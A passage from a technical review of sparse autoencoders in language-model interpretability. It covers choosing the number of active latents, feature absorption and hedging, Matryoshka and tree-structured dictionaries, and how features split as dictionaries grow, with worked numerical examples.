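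By this standard, most public autoencoders have too few active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is about 200–250, but most autoencoders in the public catalogues they checked have an L0 below 100. The L0 of 30–60 that Google recommends for Gemma 3 would also be too low if the result carries over to those models.

They acknowledge that a flat curve can rule out L0 values that are clearly too low but can't identify the best one, and that the agreement with probing weakens at high L0. They tested only a few layers and assumed that features are linear. Finding the elbow also requires training a series of autoencoders. Adjusting L0 automatically during training worked on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. They recommend the measure as one signal among several, mainly for models in fields such as biology or chemistry,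 where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

There may be no single correct L0 for all latents. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. JumpReLU autoencoders did much better than BatchTopK at high L0, perhaps because their thresholds can differ between latents. On the artificial data, the L0 of the JumpReLU autoencoders stayed close to the true value across a wide range of penalties.

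The probing peak is better evidence for a rough range than for an exact value. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found these probing tasks to be the most reliable of the quality measures it audited. But when Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs with three random seeds each, a different design scored best at probing with 16 latents for each seed. The peak may also reflect a balance between two kinds of mistake. In *SynthSAEBench*, a higher L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but fire more often when the features were absent. If the directions of a model's related features themselves overlap, the dictionary with the lowest decoder similarity may not be the most accurate.

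### Choosing L0 by description length

Another approach, based on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, treats the autoencoder as a compression method and looks for the shortest description of the hidden states. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) used this principle to choose sparsity and dictionary size in classical sparse coding. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied it to sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression*.

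To send someone a code, it is enough to say which latents are active and how strongly. With D latents and B bits of precision for each activation, this takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

A GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation uses 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the hidden state at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible 128-token text. Its L0 would be 1, but identifying the active latent would take 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, the result of multiplying 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7.) The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are treated as exact.

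Description length therefore penalizes codes for being too sparse as well as too dense. Ayonrinde and colleagues fix an acceptable error, train autoencoders of different widths that all reach it, and choose the one with the shortest description. On images of handwritten digits, dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments, and those with a very low L0 learned nearly whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

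The method also gives a rule for when to add a joint latent for two features. Suppose each feature occurs on 10% of tokens. Adding a third latent for the combination always lowers L0, because one latent then fires instead of two when both features occur. But if the features are independent, and so coincide on 1% of tokens, the third latent lengthens the description from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per token. If they coincide on 8%, it shortens the description to 0.69 bits. Under this rule, strongly correlated features would therefore get a joint latent, even if the model represents them separately.

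*Sparse but Wrong* objects that this procedure can't select an L0 for a given width, because it requires every candidate to have nearly the same error. Hedging can also make the procedure favor the wrong dictionary. In the 50-feature experiment, the mixed dictionary reached an error of 2.73 with 5 active latents, and the correct one would need more than 5 to match it. Both have 50 latents, so if 2.73 were the acceptable error, the formula would give the mixed dictionary the shorter description. A much stricter error limit would avoid this on artificial data, but autoencoders for language models leave a substantial error at any practical L0.

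Description length may be more useful for comparing different kinds of code. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses it to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with ones that switch on small blocks of directions together. On hidden states from the vision model DINOv3, the block codes needed fewer bits for the same error at every width and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four directions did best.

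### Setting L0 for each input

*AdaptiveK* (2025) gives each input its own number of active latents, k. It trains a linear probe to estimate a text's complexity from the hidden state, then converts the score into a value of k between a chosen minimum and maximum, so more complex texts get more latents. It needs only one training run, but someone still has to choose the two limits. The method therefore allocates latents among texts without determining how many to use overall.

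*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) relates the strengths of the features to the length of the hidden state. If feature directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared strengths should add up to roughly the squared length of the state. In the Canada example, the strengths 3, 2 and 1 give 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, the same as the squared length of (3, 2, 0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder can therefore keep adding latents until the code's length matches that of the hidden state. According to *Sparse but Wrong*, this tends to produce a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical, and another setting in the loss may still affect the result.

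## Nested features and absorption

Two features are nested if one occurs only where the other does. The word "short" always starts with S, so "short" is a child of the parent feature "starts with S". A dictionary with only one latent for both features shows hedging. If it has a latent for each, the "starts with S" latent tends to fire on most words that begin with S but not on "short", and the "short" latent supplies the information that the word starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Unlike hedging, it comes from the sparsity term.

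### The saving on one word

Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1), each with strength 1. After subtracting the bias, the hidden state is (1, 0) for "sand" and (1, 1) for "short". With one latent per feature, reconstructing the hidden state for "short" requires both latents at 1, a total activation of 2. If the decoder direction of the child latent, the one for "short", turns to (0.71, 0.71), it aligns with that hidden state. The child latent can then reconstruct it alone, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

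| Dictionary | Code for "sand" | Code for "short" | Total activation for "short" | L0 for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 1 |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct both words exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is 0.59λ lower for the absorbed dictionary on every "short" token. The absorbed dictionary still has the lower loss when activations shrink to reduce the penalty. With λ = 0.4, the lowest possible loss on "short" is 0.72 with separate latents and 0.53 with absorption.

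For this code, the parent latent has to fire on "sand" and stay off on "short", although both words contain its feature at full strength. An encoder direction of (1, −1) does this, giving 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short". The parent's encoder subtracts the child's direction, while its decoder direction stays at (1, 0). Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between encoder and decoder might help find nested features in a trained dictionary, although it can have other causes.

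Gradient descent can reach the absorbed dictionary in small steps. Let δ be the share of the parent's strength that the child latent has taken over. The total activation on "short" is then

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This total falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, while the reconstruction stays exact throughout. The loss therefore does not keep the dictionary at the correct solution. Chanin and colleagues prove the same for a version in which the child's decoder direction can grow longer than 1. In that version the total falls to 1, which exaggerates the reduction.

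### Partial absorption

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument by training an L1 autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features. Feature 0 was present in 25% of samples and each of the others in 5%. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing on those samples, and the latent for feature 1 represented the sum of the two. The autoencoder still recovered the other two features, which remained independent.

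In these data every feature had a strength of exactly 1, which is unrealistic. A merged latent adds its two features in a fixed ratio, so it can't follow a parent whose strength varies. With a varying parent, the trained autoencoder gave these activations:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
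| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

An activation of 1.27 is the length of (0.78, 1), so the child latent supplies about 0.78 of the parent feature whenever it fires. The parent latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 in the second row and 0.12 in the third. The parent feature is equally strong in the first two rows, but someone who looked only at the parent latent would think it much weaker in the second.

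Absorption can also occur without strict nesting. In another run, feature 1 appeared without its parent, feature 0, 5% of the time. The parent latent still fired at only 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when feature 0 appeared alone.

### Sparsity without an L1 penalty

Newer designs still encourage absorption because they also favor codes with fewer active latents. JumpReLU's penalty adds μ for each active latent, so absorption halves the penalty on "short", from 2μ to μ, whereas an L1 penalty falls by only 29%. However, the count penalty trains only JumpReLU's thresholds, so it can't turn the parent's encoder direction away from the child. Presumably a higher threshold first switches off weak parent activations, and the reconstruction error then trains other latents to reconstruct what the parent no longer does.

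Training a TopK autoencoder favors absorption when it lowers the reconstruction error. If k = 1, the separate dictionary has to leave out one of the two features of "short", which gives an error of 1, while the absorbed dictionary has no error. Once k is large enough for every feature present, both dictionaries reconstruct equally well, and training no longer favors absorption.

Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder with k = 2, trained on 12 features of which two were nested. The frequencies they chose imply an average of 2.14 features per sample, slightly above the limit of 2. Absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, so only the absorbed dictionary can reconstruct everything. The test does not show what happens with a larger k. In a language model, though, some error always remains at practical values of k, so a latent saved on one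 feature can be used to reduce the error elsewhere.

### No latent fires only while another is active

Dorrell derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 loss, assuming an encoder that can produce the best code for every hidden state. It rules out nested latents altogether. For two latents i and j, consider only the tokens on which latent i is off. On those tokens,

(smallest aⱼ) / (average aⱼ) ≤ 1 − dᵢ · dⱼ ≤ (largest aⱼ) / (average aⱼ)

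where the average runs over all tokens and latent j is off on at least some of them. This is the condition for a pair. The full version applies the same idea to a latent's relations with all the others at once.

Let i be the parent and j the child. The child never fires on tokens where the parent is off, so its smallest and largest activations on those tokens are both 0. Then dᵢ · dⱼ must be 1, so the two latents have the same direction. Two latents with different directions can therefore never be nested in an optimal dictionary.

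The reason is the gradual shift described by δ. Moving a little of the parent's direction into the child's decoder lets the parent latent fire less on every child token, which lowers the penalty. This works only if the parent latent is active on all of those tokens, so that its activation can be reduced. If the child also fires without the parent, the parent's activation would have to become negative on those tokens. Raising the parent's activation on every token and adjusting the constant b to compensate would avoid this, but it adds more to the penalty than the shift removes if the child's activation when it fires alone is large enough compared with its average.

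The absorbed dictionary meets the condition because its child latent fires at 1.41 while the parent latent is off. The parent latent effectively means "starts with S but is not 'short'". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others".

Dorrell tested the condition on an L1 autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He checked about 14 million pairs, formed from 3,700 sufficiently active latents, and found no violations on the kind of web text used in training. Applying the same autoencoder to other layers produced violations, with more in layers farther from layer 8. French and German Wikipedia and computer code also produced violations, but English Wikipedia did not. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fires so widely that it fires every time a latent for "as" or "like" does. Dorrell proposes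 the condition as a way to detect, with little computation, that a dictionary does not suit the data.

The clean result on web text is weaker evidence than one might expect from 14 million pairs, because a single token is often enough for a pair to pass. Suppose a latent for "short" fires with strength 1 on 1% of tokens and is perpendicular to its parent. The pair would pass if the latent fired without its parent on one token at strength 0.01, and a noisy encoder could easily produce that activation. A dictionary can also pass without being optimal. In the toy data where the child appeared alone 5% of the time, the correct dictionary passes the pairwise test, but the trained autoencoder still partly absorbed the parent.

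### Spelling in Gemma

First letters are a convenient test for absorption because every word has a known correct answer. In 2024 Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that named the first letter of a few words and then asked for the first letter of another. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize each letter from the hidden state at the last word. They then looked for latents that detected the same letters in the Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

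No latent matched the probes. In one autoencoder for layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S and scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses (1 is perfect). But it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount along the probe's direction.

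Absorption can save more activation than in the equal-strength example when the child is stronger than the parent. If the parent's strength is 1 and the merged latent fires at 5, the child's own part has a strength of √(25 − 1), or about 4.9. Separate perpendicular latents would need a total activation of about 5.9, so absorption saves about 0.9, nearly all of the parent's activation. The saving grows with the child's strength because the parent then adds less to the length of the merged arrow.

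To test whether the model used this letter information, Chanin and colleagues switched off latent 1085. The model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the others, fell by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Switching off latent 1085 had no significant effect once they had removed the probe's direction from it, so the effect came from the letter component. This is good evidence that absorption hides information the model uses, and that the model has the letter information despite the gap in latent 6510.

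They measured how common this was in four steps:

1. Find the latent for a letter, or several latents if, for example, capital and small letters have their own.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer on those words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

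The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including L1 and TopK autoencoders for two other small models. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Raising L0 made the letter latents miss fewer words but also fire more often on the wrong ones.

The measure probably understates absorption. It doesn't count cases where the main latent still fires weakly, as in the toy data with varying strength, or cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

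### Benchmark scores and HiPACE

*SAEBench* turned the first-letter test into a standard score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes it as the share of a concept's cases that the main latent misses and other latents cover. If the "starts with S" latent misses three words in ten and more specific latents cover all three, the score is 30%. In the benchmark's results, low L0 is again associated with high absorption. Chanin left this score out of his 2026 audit of the benchmark because it diagnoses one failure, so the audit does not show how reliable small differences in the score are.

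*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) measured absorption in several designs with about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 small. Matryoshka autoencoders did better than TopK. Matching pursuit did much worse, which is surprising because it had recovered nested concepts in artificial data. One possible reason is that its greedy first step favors a single latent that covers both parent and child.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for nearly the reverse process, in which the children lose their latents and only the parent's remains. Their model gives each child, such as apple or banana, a shared "fruit" direction of strength 1 plus a direction of its own with strength α. If k children are present at once, a dictionary can code each of them exactly, at a penalty of μk. Or it can use one fruit latent with an activation of k, at a penalty of μ and an error of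 α²k. The fruit latent is cheaper when

μ > α²k / (k − 1)

For three fruits and α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.375. With only one fruit present, the child latent is always better.

In simulated data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings. These checks compared the losses of the two codes without training an autoencoder, so they mainly confirm the algebra. Trained TopK autoencoders are a better test, and they switched within one step of the predicted limit on active latents in 12 of 16 settings.

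The evidence from a language model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues first registered a prediction that, in Pythia-160m, word families with a higher threshold would be less likely to share one dominant latent. The prediction required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41, which they attribute to differences in family size. They then developed a new measure that compares how well the dictionary's decoder directions match the parent and the children. They fixed its definition before testing it on new families, and found correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Random groupings of words did not produce correlations this strong. Using new families reduces the risk that the measure fits only the original data, but the two layers needed different versions of it, and the test covers one small model. The results support the idea that the objective trades general latents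 against specific ones, but the test does not measure how often a "starts with S" latent skips a word.

### Matryoshka training

Absorption depends on nested data and on a loss that rewards shorter codes. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes the data by breaking up co-occurrence patterns in the training text, and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. It is not obvious why this should help with spelling, since "short" starts with S whatever text surrounds it.

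Matryoshka training changes the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named it after nested Russian dolls. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the hidden state on their own:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the latents in the smallest prefix, x̂₂ uses those and some more, and x̂ₙ uses all of them. BatchTopK or a penalty enforces sparsity as usual.

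Suppose the smallest prefix contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On the token "short", the prefix's error is 1 if the "starts with S" latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, because the prefix then reconstructs nothing. Absorption would therefore add 1 to the loss on each "short" token, while at λ = 0.4 it would reduce the full dictionary's L1 penalty by only 0.23. Early latents also have to help reconstruct many tokens, so they tend to represent general features.

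On artificial data with a tree of features, a standard autoencoder absorbed parent features into their children, while the Matryoshka version kept the parent latents active. On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka version had much less absorption and less overlap between decoder directions, but left more variance unexplained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, a forum summary of the work, reports that its effect on the model's predictions was similar to that of BatchTopK.

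The drawback is hedging, because a small prefix is a narrow dictionary. When a prefix contains only the parent latent, training pushes that latent towards the child, as it does with the single latent in the earlier hedging example.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues try to balance hedging against absorption by multiplying the loss of each prefix by a weight. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so the right weights might make the two cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0 on the inner prefix gave absorption, a very large weight gave hedging, and 0.25 gave nearly correct latents.

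The Gemma-2-2B experiments used five prefixes, from 128 to 32,768 latents, with ten autoencoders trained for each setting. Weighting each prefix 0.75 times as much as the next larger prefix worked best on several measures, including probing, and kept absorption low. Another of these measures, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether removing a concept's latents leaves related concepts intact. Chanin's later audit found that scores on this measure can fall as an autoencoder trains, so the gain there is weak evidence of a better autoencoder. The toy models also show that a single weight cannot always correct every latent, because pairs of features differ in how often they occur together.

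### Tree-structured dictionaries

A more direct remedy is to build the nesting into the code. Cao and colleagues assign latents to parents and allow a child to fire only if its parent does:

aᵢ = (usual activation) if the parent is active, and aᵢ = 0 otherwise

A parent latent that didn't fire on "short" would now turn off its child latent as well. With TopK, the parent takes one of the k places whenever the child fires, so switching off the parent can't free a place for another latent while the child is active. A parent could still satisfy the rule with an activation of 0.01, leaving the child to do nearly all the reconstruction. The loss discourages this by also requiring the upper levels of the tree to reconstruct the hidden state without the levels below, as in Matryoshka training.

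Such a tree consists of exactly the pairs that Dorrell's condition rules out under the ordinary loss. The tree structure therefore has to be imposed, because an autoencoder with an unconstrained code would lower its loss by removing that structure.

On GPT-2 small, the tree had about as little absorption as a Matryoshka autoencoder and reconstructed hidden states better than both Matryoshka and TopK. It also left many latents dead, because a child latent is rarely trained if its parent rarely fires. Cao and colleagues regularly move dead child latents to parents that fire more often, which helps but does not solve the problem.

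Even if one latent fires only when another does, its concept may not be a narrower case of the other's. One latent in a tree fired on about 20% of tokens with no recognizable pattern, and many unrelated latents fired only when it did. Another responded mainly to time words such as "today" and "morning", but one of its apparent children fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the parent was only weakly active. Cao and colleagues therefore also use a probe to find the direction of the child's concept, then check whether both latents' decoder directions point towards it. Their trees contain many more pairs that pass this test than the other designs do, but some assigned pairs still fail.

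## What changes as the dictionary grows

A wider dictionary usually reconstructs hidden states more accurately at the same L0. Some of its extra latents represent features that a narrower dictionary left out, while others only split or recombine what the narrower one already represented. The proportion of each depends on both the width and the sparsity rule.

### From one base64 latent to many

Anthropic's researchers described splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same small transformer. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The middle one had three. One fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text, though the researchers saw no pattern in the third at first. The largest dictionary had many more base64 latents.

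The model's predictions reflect these distinctions. Its tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so a digit token never follows a single digit, and the digit latent gave little weight to digits as the next token. Splitting also explained some odd latents in the smallest dictionary, which fired on every instance of one token, such as a word-initial "P". Wider dictionaries instead had many "P" latents, each for a different context.

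Some latents in the wider dictionaries combined parts of several latents from narrower ones, so the splits did not form a simple tree. Even so, the researchers conjectured that dictionary learning with unlimited width would return an ideal set of features. If so, a narrow dictionary would be a summary of that set, and the choice of width would matter less than it seems.

### How error falls with width

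Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of TopK autoencoders on GPT-4. For a fixed number k of active latents, it has the form

unexplained variance ≈ A × n^(−c) + e

where n is the number of latents and A, c and e depend on k. At k = 128, their fit gives c ≈ 0.22 and e ≈ 0.18. Widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 131,072 latents lowers the predicted error from about 0.43 to 0.34, and no width would bring it below 0.18. At k = 32 the error falls more slowly (c ≈ 0.16) towards a slightly higher floor of 0.20. Gao and colleagues suggest that noise in the hidden states could explain such a floor. They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error.

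A lower error at greater width does not necessarily mean a better dictionary. With k = 1 and unlimited width, an autoencoder could reconstruct perfectly by using a separate latent for every possible hidden state, but those latents would reveal nothing about how the hidden states are structured.

The curve's shape may come from how feature frequency falls with rank. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat a dictionary's width as a fixed number of latents to divide among features. If every feature is a single direction with the same strength, the best dictionary of n latents gives one to each of the n most frequent features. Suppose the i-th most frequent feature occurs on a share of tokens proportional to 1/iˢ, with s greater than 1. The features left out then add an error proportional to n^(−(s−1)), a power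 law like the fitted one. An exponent of 0.22 would correspond to s = 1.22.

However, a smooth curve does not prove that the new latents represent new features. If a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1, a point midway between two neighbouring latents needs a total activation of 1.41 with four latents evenly spaced around the circle, 1.08 with eight, and 1.01 with 24. Each addition lowers the L1 penalty slightly, and if the feature is active often enough, these small reductions can lower the loss more than a latent for a rare feature would.

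Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where s = 1.5 and only the most frequent feature was curved, with an error that fell slowly as it received more latents. A dictionary with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. In their model, this poor coverage occurs when the curved feature's error with n latents falls as n^(−β), with β below s − 1. They leave open whether real dictionaries are in this regime, since nobody knows s or the shapes of a language model's features. In their toy data, extra latents soon stopped helping when the points also varied in distance from the centre, so the problem may be mild.

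### Missing and composed latents

Moving the extra latents into a narrower dictionary is a more direct way to find out what they do. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call this stitching. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small, with an L0 between 35 and 44. The squared error fell from 2.72 in the narrowest to 1.14 in the widest. The first doubling of width lowered the error by 18% and the last by 6%, though every dictionary had the same 300 million training tokens, which may have been too few for the widest.

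Adding a latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one tended to lower the reconstruction error if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. There were 657 such latents, including one for the phrase "make sure". Together they lowered the error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the gap between the two dictionaries. Adding latents with a closer counterpart tended to raise the error, because the combined dictionary then reconstructed the same thing twice. These latents had to replace their counterparts instead of being added, and this almost always lowered L0. The method also worked on two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, with a similarity threshold of 0.4.

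Some of these replacements resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary at once. Leask and colleagues illustrate why with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. A dictionary with room for nine can give each combination its own latent, so only one needs to be active. A "blue square" latent lowers the total activation, as a merged latent does in absorption, but here neither feature is nested in the other.

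Leask and colleagues looked for such compositions by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for "Einstein" as a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked that latent out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

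This is good evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that they are composed of simpler features. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. GPT-2 may have a separate Einstein feature whose direction overlaps with those for science and Germany. Absorption could also add these components, because text about Einstein is nearly always about a scientist.

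Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to try several. In their tests, the best width for detecting a concept using a single latent differed between datasets. Wider dictionaries were generally worse at removing one concept without affecting others.

### One latent for every token

Dorrell shows that if the supply of latents is unlimited, the L1 penalty makes one latent per token an optimal solution. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs one token's hidden state with two latents that point in different directions. A new latent that points straight from the bias b to that reconstruction gives the same result with less total activation, because the direct route is shorter. With enough latents, the same replacement works for every token. Finer splits therefore keep lowering the loss until it matches the loss of one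 latent per token.

Fewer latents are enough if some hidden states lie on the same ray from b. For example, two states that equal (2, 1) and (4, 2) after subtracting b can share a latent, which fires twice as strongly on the second. States within λ/2 of b need no latent, by the same threshold that applies to a single direction. The number of latents required is the number of distinct rays from b that contain the remaining states.

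The position of the bias b affects that number. With one latent per ray and a very small λ, each activation equals the state's distance from b, so the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data. Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a cross. The bias settled at the centre and only four latents stayed active, one for each arm.

Two hidden states in a language model would rarely lie on exactly the same ray, because all their features would have to differ in strength by the same factor. Changing the code for "Canada" from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 2.1, 1) puts it on a new ray. But real dictionaries are far from this limit. A new latent can lower the loss if any residual is longer than λ/2, which was 2.5 for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. If those hidden states had 4,096 dimensions, an explained variance of 0.65 would allow a typical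 residual length of about 38. At practical widths, the result describes a pressure towards finer latents but does not predict which latents a dictionary will contain.

A stronger sparsity penalty might stop feature splitting at a smaller dictionary size. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a test on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, using dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents. The measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew when the L1 coefficient was 0.1 or more, but kept rising when it was 0.01. A coefficient of 10 suppressed features altogether. The networks had learned only three simple tasks, so the plateau may not occur in a language model.

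### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a result that seems to contradict Dorrell's. They prove that, under certain conditions, dictionaries of growing width recover a growing list of the most frequent true features. Their main assumptions are:

- Every hidden state is exactly a sum of K directions from a fixed list of M, with positive strengths that vary over a continuous range.
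- Each feature sometimes occurs without any given other feature.
- The learned dictionary has m latents, fewer than M, and may use up to K of them per input. Its squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible.
- No small group of directions is nearly redundant, in either the true dictionary or the learned one.

The last condition has a precise form. For any multipliers v₁ to vₘ, positive or negative, of which at most 2K are nonzero,

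‖v₁d₁ + … + vₘdₘ‖ ≥ γ × ‖v‖

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In other words, adding and subtracting a few directions can't make them nearly cancel.

If pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain feature i, the theorem guarantees its recovery when

pᵢ ≥ C × (sum of the frequencies of all features ranked below m)

The constant C does not depend on m or M. A feature is recovered when some latent has nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. As m grows, the sum on the right shrinks, so more features qualify.

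The guarantee is weak. If frequencies are proportional to 1/iˢ, the number of features it covers grows as m^(1−1/s). For s = 2 this is the square root of the width, or about 1,000 features for a million latents, before allowing for C. For s = 1 (Zipf's law), it covers almost nothing until m is close to M. Peng and colleagues got much better results in simulations with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with eight features present at a time. At s = 1.6 and the correct k, about 94–96% of the latents in each narrower dictionary had a match in every wider one. These data are easier than those of Korznikov and colleagues, which had more features present at a time in fewer dimensions.

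### Why the two results are compatible

The redundancy condition rules out a dictionary with one latent per token. Suppose two tokens contain the same two perpendicular features, at strengths (1, 1) and (1, 0.9). Separate latents for these two tokens would have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Setting v to (1, −1) in the condition shows that the cosine similarity of any pair can be at most 1 − γ², which is 0.75 for γ = 0.5. Because strengths vary continuously, a dictionary with one latent per token would contain many such near-duplicates.

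For K of 2 or more, the condition also excludes many composed latents. The directions for blue, square and blue square lie in one plane, so a combination of the three cancels exactly. The nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes also fails the condition, since blue square + red circle equals blue circle + red square. Ordinary training does not enforce the condition, so the theorem describes what a wide dictionary contains only if training happens to avoid redundancy.

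The two papers also study different losses. Dorrell's L1 penalty depends on total activation, so a latent pointing directly at a hidden state always lowers the loss. Peng and colleagues use only the squared error and allow at most K active latents. If K is large enough for the true features, a composed latent doesn't lower the loss on inputs that the dictionary already reconstructs.

This difference matters most for nested features, where a child feature fires only when its parent does. Dorrell's condition rules out such a child, but Peng and colleagues prove that a wide enough dictionary recovers the firing patterns of both parent and child. They assume that the child is sometimes stronger than its parent. In absorption, the child latent takes over a fixed share of the parent's strength. Under their assumption, it can't do this without requiring a negative parent activation on some inputs.

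Their account of splitting follows from how many latents a family of features receives. Take a "pet" feature with two children, "cat" and "dog":

| Latents for the family | Best directions | Does one latent fire on both animals? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pet, with some cat and some dog | Yes |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | No |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | Yes |

The parent latent should therefore disappear at a middle width and return at a larger one. But its return requires two active latents per input instead of one. If k is too low, the two composed latents can remain the better choice at any dictionary width. Under an L1 penalty, they also have the lower total activation, so the objective does not favor the parent's return.

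### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search. They trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million vectors from Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Widths ranged from 512 to 131,072, and k rose with width from 32 to 128.

In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents had a match in every one of the five larger dictionaries. Two latents matched if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could be used only once per comparison. Comparing firing patterns instead of directions gave 60% and 66%. Raising k to 128 in the 4,096-latent dictionaries lowered the percentages matched by direction to 59% and 64%. At most widths, latents that fired often were more likely to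 persist, as the theory predicts.

These rates are far above chance, but a similarity of 0.7 is a loose standard for purity. In the earlier absorption example, the "short" latent at (0.71, 0.71) has a similarity of 0.71 with the pure direction (0, 1), so it would count as a match even though it contains as much of "starts with S" as of "short".

The second test compared pairs of 16,384-latent dictionaries trained on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in the other dictionary. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, the share was at most 15% and typically about 1%. Many of the pairs shared some training data, which probably raised the match rates. Only two comparisons used entirely separate datasets, such as Wikipedia text and non-Wikipedia text.

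For nested features, the team used first letters of words, places and biological species. The average score for detecting a category with a single latent was highest at one of the two largest widths, for broad and narrow categories alike. In the Gemini dictionaries, the latent for words starting with "a" disappeared and came back. The table gives the share of words in four groups on which the best "a" latent fired:

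| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

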